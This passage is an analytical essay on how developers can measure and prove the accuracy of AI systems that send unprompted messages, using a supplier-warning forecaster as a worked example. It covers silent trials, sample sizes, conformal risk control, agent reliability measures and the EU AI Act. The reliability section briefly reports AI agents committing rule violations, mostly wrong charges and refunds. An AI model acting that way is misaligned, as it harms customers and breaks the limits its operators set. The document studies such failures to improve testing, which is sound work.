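Releasing Pulse as an opt-in feature to a small group first was a reasonable choice. OpenAI could not have proved beforehand that every card would be useful, because laboratory tests can't show whether a particular subscriber has already finished a project or wants more news about tennis. The break-even threshold depends on how much each recipient gains from good cards and is bothered by bad ones. An opt-in lets people apply their own threshold, so someone who enjoys one good idea a week can keep the cards even if others would find them annoying and turn them off. Starting with few users also limited the harm from errors, most of which probably wasted only a moment.

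This argument works best when users know roughly what they are agreeing to. By the thresholds calculated earlier, an assistant that is right 60% of the time would help users on balance when it tells them a meeting has moved, but harm them when it suggests a faster route. A warning that an assistant "won't always get things right" is true at both 60% and 95% accuracy, so it can't help users decide whether to agree.

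As supporters of early release would point out, people can learn by using the product how often its suggestions are irrelevant or badly timed. But they will underestimate how often it makes false statements, because they won't recognise some of them, and how often it misses important events. The people who sign up first also differ from those who follow, so their satisfaction doesn't show that later users will be satisfied. For example, a Pro subscriber with a full calendar and a taste for new software may benefit from an alert that a Plus subscriber would find useless.

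Opt-in also does nothing to protect people who haven't opted in. An iPhone owner can accept the risk of a garbled headline for herself, but not on behalf of the BBC or the man it falsely describes. An assistant that reads email will draw conclusions about the people who wrote it, and it may wrongly tell its user that a builder overcharged her, a risk the builder never accepted.

The best compromise is to divide testing by what users can judge. Developers should measure factual errors before launch, since users can't catch them reliably and checkers often can. These errors include a shortened headline that changes the meaning, a wrong date for ticket sales, and a reported bill increase that didn't happen. Developers can leave taste and timing to opt-in and feedback, because only the recipient can judge them. They should also test recall before people start to depend on an assistant, for instance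 by placing known price rises in test accounts and counting how many it reports.

Such tests would delay a release and would not cover everything, particularly for an assistant that works across thousands of apps. The delay seems easiest to justify when a correct message saves only a few seconds, as Apple's summaries did. It does more harm when people are missing things that matter to them. In those cases, developers can run a small opt-in release alongside the testing, but the invitation should include the error rates measured so far, even if they are unimpressive, so that people can decide whether the messages are worth having.

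## How to show that a system meets a threshold

OpenAI widened access to dots without publishing how often their alerts were right. A developer who wants to publish such a figure has to decide which messages to check, how many to check, and what to do if the figure later drops. AI forecasting is a good worked example. Forecasting systems now have an excellent record on the questions people give them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting startup Mantic, says the most advanced systems can also write their own questions about the future and estimate the answers. He adds that companies "are interested in risks and how to monitor them".

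Suppose an operator has a system that does well in forecasting tournaments and wants it to warn manufacturers, unasked, when a supplier is likely to miss a delivery in the next 90 days. A warning counts as correct if the supplier misses a delivery in that period. The operator should settle this definition before counting any warnings, because the disputes over sepsis and gunshot alerts were largely about which alerts counted as correct.

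The threshold, p*, depends on how the manufacturer responds to a warning. Suppose a correct warning saves the manufacturer $100,000 and takes almost no time to read. If the manufacturer orders spare parts, a false warning might waste $50,000, so p* is 50/150, or 33%. If it drops the supplier, a false warning might cost $1.9 million, so p* is 1,900/2,000, or 95%.

### A record on other people's questions

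In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, which no AI had won before.

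Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" here means the analysis could not distinguish the two groups statistically. Its author, a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, considers tournament wins closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head contests, and says AI systems are still sometimes overconfident. The good record is also recent. A 2025 study by Nel, cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), found that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate.

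The record also covers only some kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election, but nobody knows how far that success extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The manufacturer's question is partly conditional, because the manufacturer wants to know what will happen if it does nothing.

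### Choosing the most striking estimate

Tournament organisers choose questions whose answers are in doubt, but most suppliers deliver on time. Late deliveries are therefore much less common than the events tournaments ask about, and a system calibrated on tournament questions will be overconfident when it predicts them, as the first section explained. Letting the system choose its own topics adds more error.

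Suppose every supplier has a 10% risk of missing a delivery. The system's estimates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around that figure and are too high as often as too low. Anyone who asks about a particular supplier gets an answer that is right on average. But if the system scans all the suppliers and warns about the one with the highest estimate, it will nearly always pick one it has overestimated. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are:

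| Suppliers scanned | Highest estimate, on average | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 10% |

Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. It gets worse as the system scans more topics, although the system itself has not changed.

Real suppliers differ in risk, so a high estimate partly reflects a higher true risk and partly reflects error. If the true risks vary among suppliers as much as the errors do, about half of the gap between a high estimate and the average is error. With an average of 10%, an estimate of 20% then points to a true risk of about 15%. The operator can correct for this by moving every estimate towards the average, but must first find out how much the true risks vary among the suppliers the system scans, which a tournament record doesn't show. Once the estimates are calibrated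 on those suppliers, choosing the highest no longer overstates the risk, because events estimated at 20% happen 20% of the time.

People who bet on forecasts have the same problem, because they look for questions where their estimate differs most from the market's, and a large difference may just be their own error. Their results are mixed. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch, which bets where its system disagrees with the market, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast 104 football matches, and betting against the market was unprofitable for all four. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but luck probably contributed, because this is one of the most striking results among a great many traders.

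### How many warnings to check

If the system's precision were exactly 95%, the chance that n independent warnings would all be right is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 warnings this is 4.8%. So if the operator checks 59 warnings and finds no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that precision is above 95%. For any other precision, the number required is:

n = log(0.05) ÷ log(precision), rounded up

A single error raises the number by more than half:

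| Precision to show | No false warnings | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 6,300 |

Even a perfect result from the 57 people in Apple's test of full heart notifications would have fallen just short of showing 95%.

The operator must decide in advance how many warnings to test and how many errors to permit. If it instead waits for a run of 59 correct warnings, a system with 90% precision will produce one after about 5,000 warnings on average. Testing one version after another has a similar effect. If ten versions all have exactly 95% precision, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck.

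A small test that permits no errors also rejects many good systems, so a longer test that permits a few is usually worth the extra time. A system with 99% precision has only a 55% chance of getting 59 warnings right in a row. If the operator checks 181 warnings and allows up to four errors, the standard of proof is the same, and that system passes about 96% of the time.

It is much easier to show that a system meets a lower threshold. If manufacturers use the warnings only to order spare parts, the operator has to show a precision above 33%, and 11 correct warnings out of 20 would show that with 95% confidence. The operator could therefore start by issuing warnings for ordering parts, long before it could justify advising anyone to drop a supplier.

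### Correlated and severe errors

These numbers assume that errors are independent, but one false report that a port has closed could trigger warnings about ten suppliers at once. Suppose the operator checks 300 warnings that come in 30 groups of ten, and the correlation between errors within a group is 0.5. A standard approximation gives the equivalent number of independent warnings:

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

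The operator appears to have enough warnings to show a precision of 99%, but errors within a group of warnings can be correlated, and after allowing for that, it doesn't have enough to show even 95%. If it finds no errors, it can't estimate the correlation, so the safest course is to count each group as one warning.

Asking a second model to confirm each warning may not help much. In the World Cup test, all four models predicted the same result in 92% of matches. Some of that agreement is reasonable because one team is clearly stronger, but models given the same news are also likely to make the same mistakes.

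Severe errors can be too rare to appear in a test. If one warning in 1,000 falsely reports that a sound supplier is insolvent, a test of 299 warnings has a 74% chance of containing no such error. To show with 95% confidence that these errors occur less than once in 10,000 warnings, the operator would need to test about 30,000 warnings and find none. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in AI agents in which most failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

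The operator can prevent some severe errors by design. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) proposes letting a component that can make things up influence which question a system answers, but never the value it returns. A language model could decide that a supplier's debt is worth mentioning, while a fixed program looks up the figure. This prevents invented debts without thousands of tests. It can't make the forecast reliable, because the program can't look up next month's deliveries. Because an accusation of insolvency is so damaging, a person should check the evidence before the system sends the warning.

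### The silent trial

The first test should be a silent trial on real suppliers, in which the operator records the system's warnings without sending them, then waits 90 days to see whether each was right. Nobody acts on the warnings, so they can't affect the outcomes. Unlike a tournament, the trial covers the topics the system chooses. The operator can also check manufacturers' delivery records for missed deliveries that the system failed to predict, and so measure recall as well as precision.

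The main drawback is the time it takes. At three independent warnings a week, the operator needs 20 weeks to collect 59 warnings, nearly two years to collect 299, and 19 years to collect 2,995, plus 90 days in each case for the last outcomes to be known.

Replaying past events is faster than running a silent trial. Forecasting companies can give a system a snapshot of old data and ask it to predict events that have since happened. But the underlying model may have learned about those events in training, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites work by Li and colleagues in which telling models to forget failed to reproduce real ignorance. Replays are therefore most useful for events after the model's training data ends, which may leave only a few months of deliveries to test. They are a good way to find faults before the silent trial, but a poor substitute for it.

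### Setting the cutoff with conformal risk control

The silent trial also provides data for choosing a cutoff, the estimated risk above which the system sends a warning. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for choosing a cutoff with a mathematical guarantee. The method starts with a loss, a number that measures how bad the result of each case is. The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious.

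For the supplier warnings, the loss could be 1 if the system sends a false warning about a supplier and 0 otherwise. Suppose the silent trial covered n cases, and a given cutoff would have produced k false warnings. The operator chooses the lowest cutoff for which:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the permitted rate

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst result in the next case. With 1,000 cases and a permitted rate of 1%, the cutoff may produce at most nine false warnings in the trial. The method then guarantees that the chance of a false warning in the next case is no more than 1%, however poor the forecasting model is, although a poor model would have to give fewer warnings.

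This guarantee applies to false warnings per case examined, not to precision. If the same cutoff produced six correct warnings along with the nine false ones, precision would be only 40%, which is high enough for ordering spare parts but far too low for dropping a supplier.

The method can't control precision directly, because raising the cutoff sometimes removes more correct warnings than false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail badly when greater caution can increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the procedure for choosing the cutoff is stable, which roughly means that one more case would hardly change the result.

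The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of trial data, so an operator with an unlucky set may exceed the permitted rate. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of a growth that software missed on medical images. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the results must have been above 10%.

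The assumption most likely to fail is that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that the next case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the past ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may violate this assumption and adapts the method to such data. *CARE* (2026), which uses the method to limit invented statements in medical summaries, requires new documents to be exchangeable with the old ones. A war or a new tariff could make this year's deliveries unlike last year's. Tournament questions already differ from deliveries, so a cutoff chosen from the system's tournament record would have no guarantee for deliveries.

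### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A system can pass a test of precision and still be erratic. It might warn about a supplier on one run but not on the next, with identical data. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University propose 12 measures of such problems, in four groups. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

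The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made some of the models' tools fail.

| Quality | What it means | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs give the same result | Low for all models |
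| Robustness | Performance holds up when tools fail or wording changes | Good when tools failed, but rewording still caused trouble for many models |
| Predictability | Stated confidence shows when the model will succeed | Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the ability to tell successes from failures did not |
| Safety | Violations of rules are rare and mild | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

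The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. In five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. Combined scores for the first three qualities rose only slightly over two years, while accuracy improved much more.

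Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They cite aviation, where American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No silent trial of supplier warnings could show an error rate close to that low.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one way of running the models on each, and a language model judged the safety violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks and the judge. And every task began with a request, so the results don't show how consistently models choose what to tell people unasked.

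The operator could adapt the method with little effort by running the system five times on the same day's suppliers, each time with a different wording of the instruction to look for serious risks, and counting how many warnings appear in every run. A warning that appears in only three of the five runs reaches the manufacturer partly by luck. The finding about predictability matters even more here, because a cutoff is useful only if the system gives higher estimates to the suppliers that will fail, and better calibration alone doesn't ensure that.

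### Limited release and a randomised comparison

A silent trial can't show what manufacturers will do with the warnings, or whether they already know about the problem. The next stage is to send warnings to a few manufacturers that have agreed to take part and know the precision measured so far. At first, the warnings should suggest only stocking spare parts, because suppliers haven't agreed to the trial and a false warning could lose them a customer.

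Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an AI agent leaves its pilot stage. They think the requirements should be stricter when no person reviews the output. By that reasoning, a system that warns a purchasing manager may be acceptable at a precision far too low for one that cancels orders automatically.

The operator can test whether the warnings help by running a randomised comparison, as the SCREEN trial did for sepsis alerts. For each warning the system produces, the operator randomly selects whether to send it to the manufacturer, and records what happens either way. Manufacturers must agree to this beforehand, and the operator shouldn't withhold a warning about anything dangerous, such as a faulty brake part.

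Comparing outcomes with and without warnings takes more data than testing precision. Suppose 40% of missed deliveries stop a production line when the manufacturer gets no warning, and 30% do when it gets one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the operator needs about 360 missed deliveries in each group. If its system produces two correct warnings a week, collecting all 720 cases would take about seven years. A small operator would have to use an earlier sign of benefit, such as whether manufacturers found replacement parts in time, or pool its results with those of other operators.

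### A withdrawal rule fixed in advance

Precision can fall after release because the world changes or because the operator updates the model. Before release, the operator should decide what would make it switch the service off, since it will be reluctant to do so once clients are paying.

If warnings must be 95% right, the operator might withdraw the system at the sixth false warning in any block of 100. A system with a precision of 98% would trigger this rule in about 1.5% of blocks. One whose precision had dropped to 90% would trigger it in 94% of blocks, typically around the 60th warning. At three warnings a week, that system would run below the threshold for about 20 weeks, and the operator may wait another 90 days to learn the outcomes. The operator therefore also needs a faster rule for severe errors, such as suspending all warnings after one false report of insolvency until it finds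 the cause.

Live warnings are also harder to score than silent ones. A manufacturer that receives a warning might prevent the missed delivery by paying the supplier early, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. The operator can avoid this problem by continuing to withhold a small random share of warnings and scoring those, although it will take time to collect enough of them. A major update to the model should go through a new silent trial before it replaces the old version.

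### Who could set the number

The operator knows the system best but gains from a low threshold. The manufacturer is better placed to set it, because it pays for most false warnings and knows what a missed delivery would cost. It could write the required precision, the definition of a correct warning and the rule for withdrawal into the contract. But it has little reason to consider the harm to a supplier it wrongly drops, and only a law or the risk of a lawsuit is likely to make either company do so.

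The accuracy rule in the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, and some products that already need an independent safety assessment. The rule probably would not cover ordinary supplier warnings, but it might cover a similar system that informed the police.

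Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't define "appropriate". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) explains that accuracy here means how well the system does its intended task, and that the Act prescribes neither a measure nor a minimum. Providers must choose their measures, justify them, and document the accuracy they expect overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases they may assess their own compliance.

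The Act also tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover mainly procedure and to let providers and, ultimately, the authorities that enforce the Act decide what error rate is acceptable. They argue that a uniform threshold couldn't work, because the right level depends on what the system is for. Software that replaces dermatologists' skin checks would have to outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to. By the same reasoning, the supplier warnings would need to meet a higher standard if the manufacturer replaced its supply analysts with the system.

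The accuracy rule does not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed it, partly because the standards were late (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
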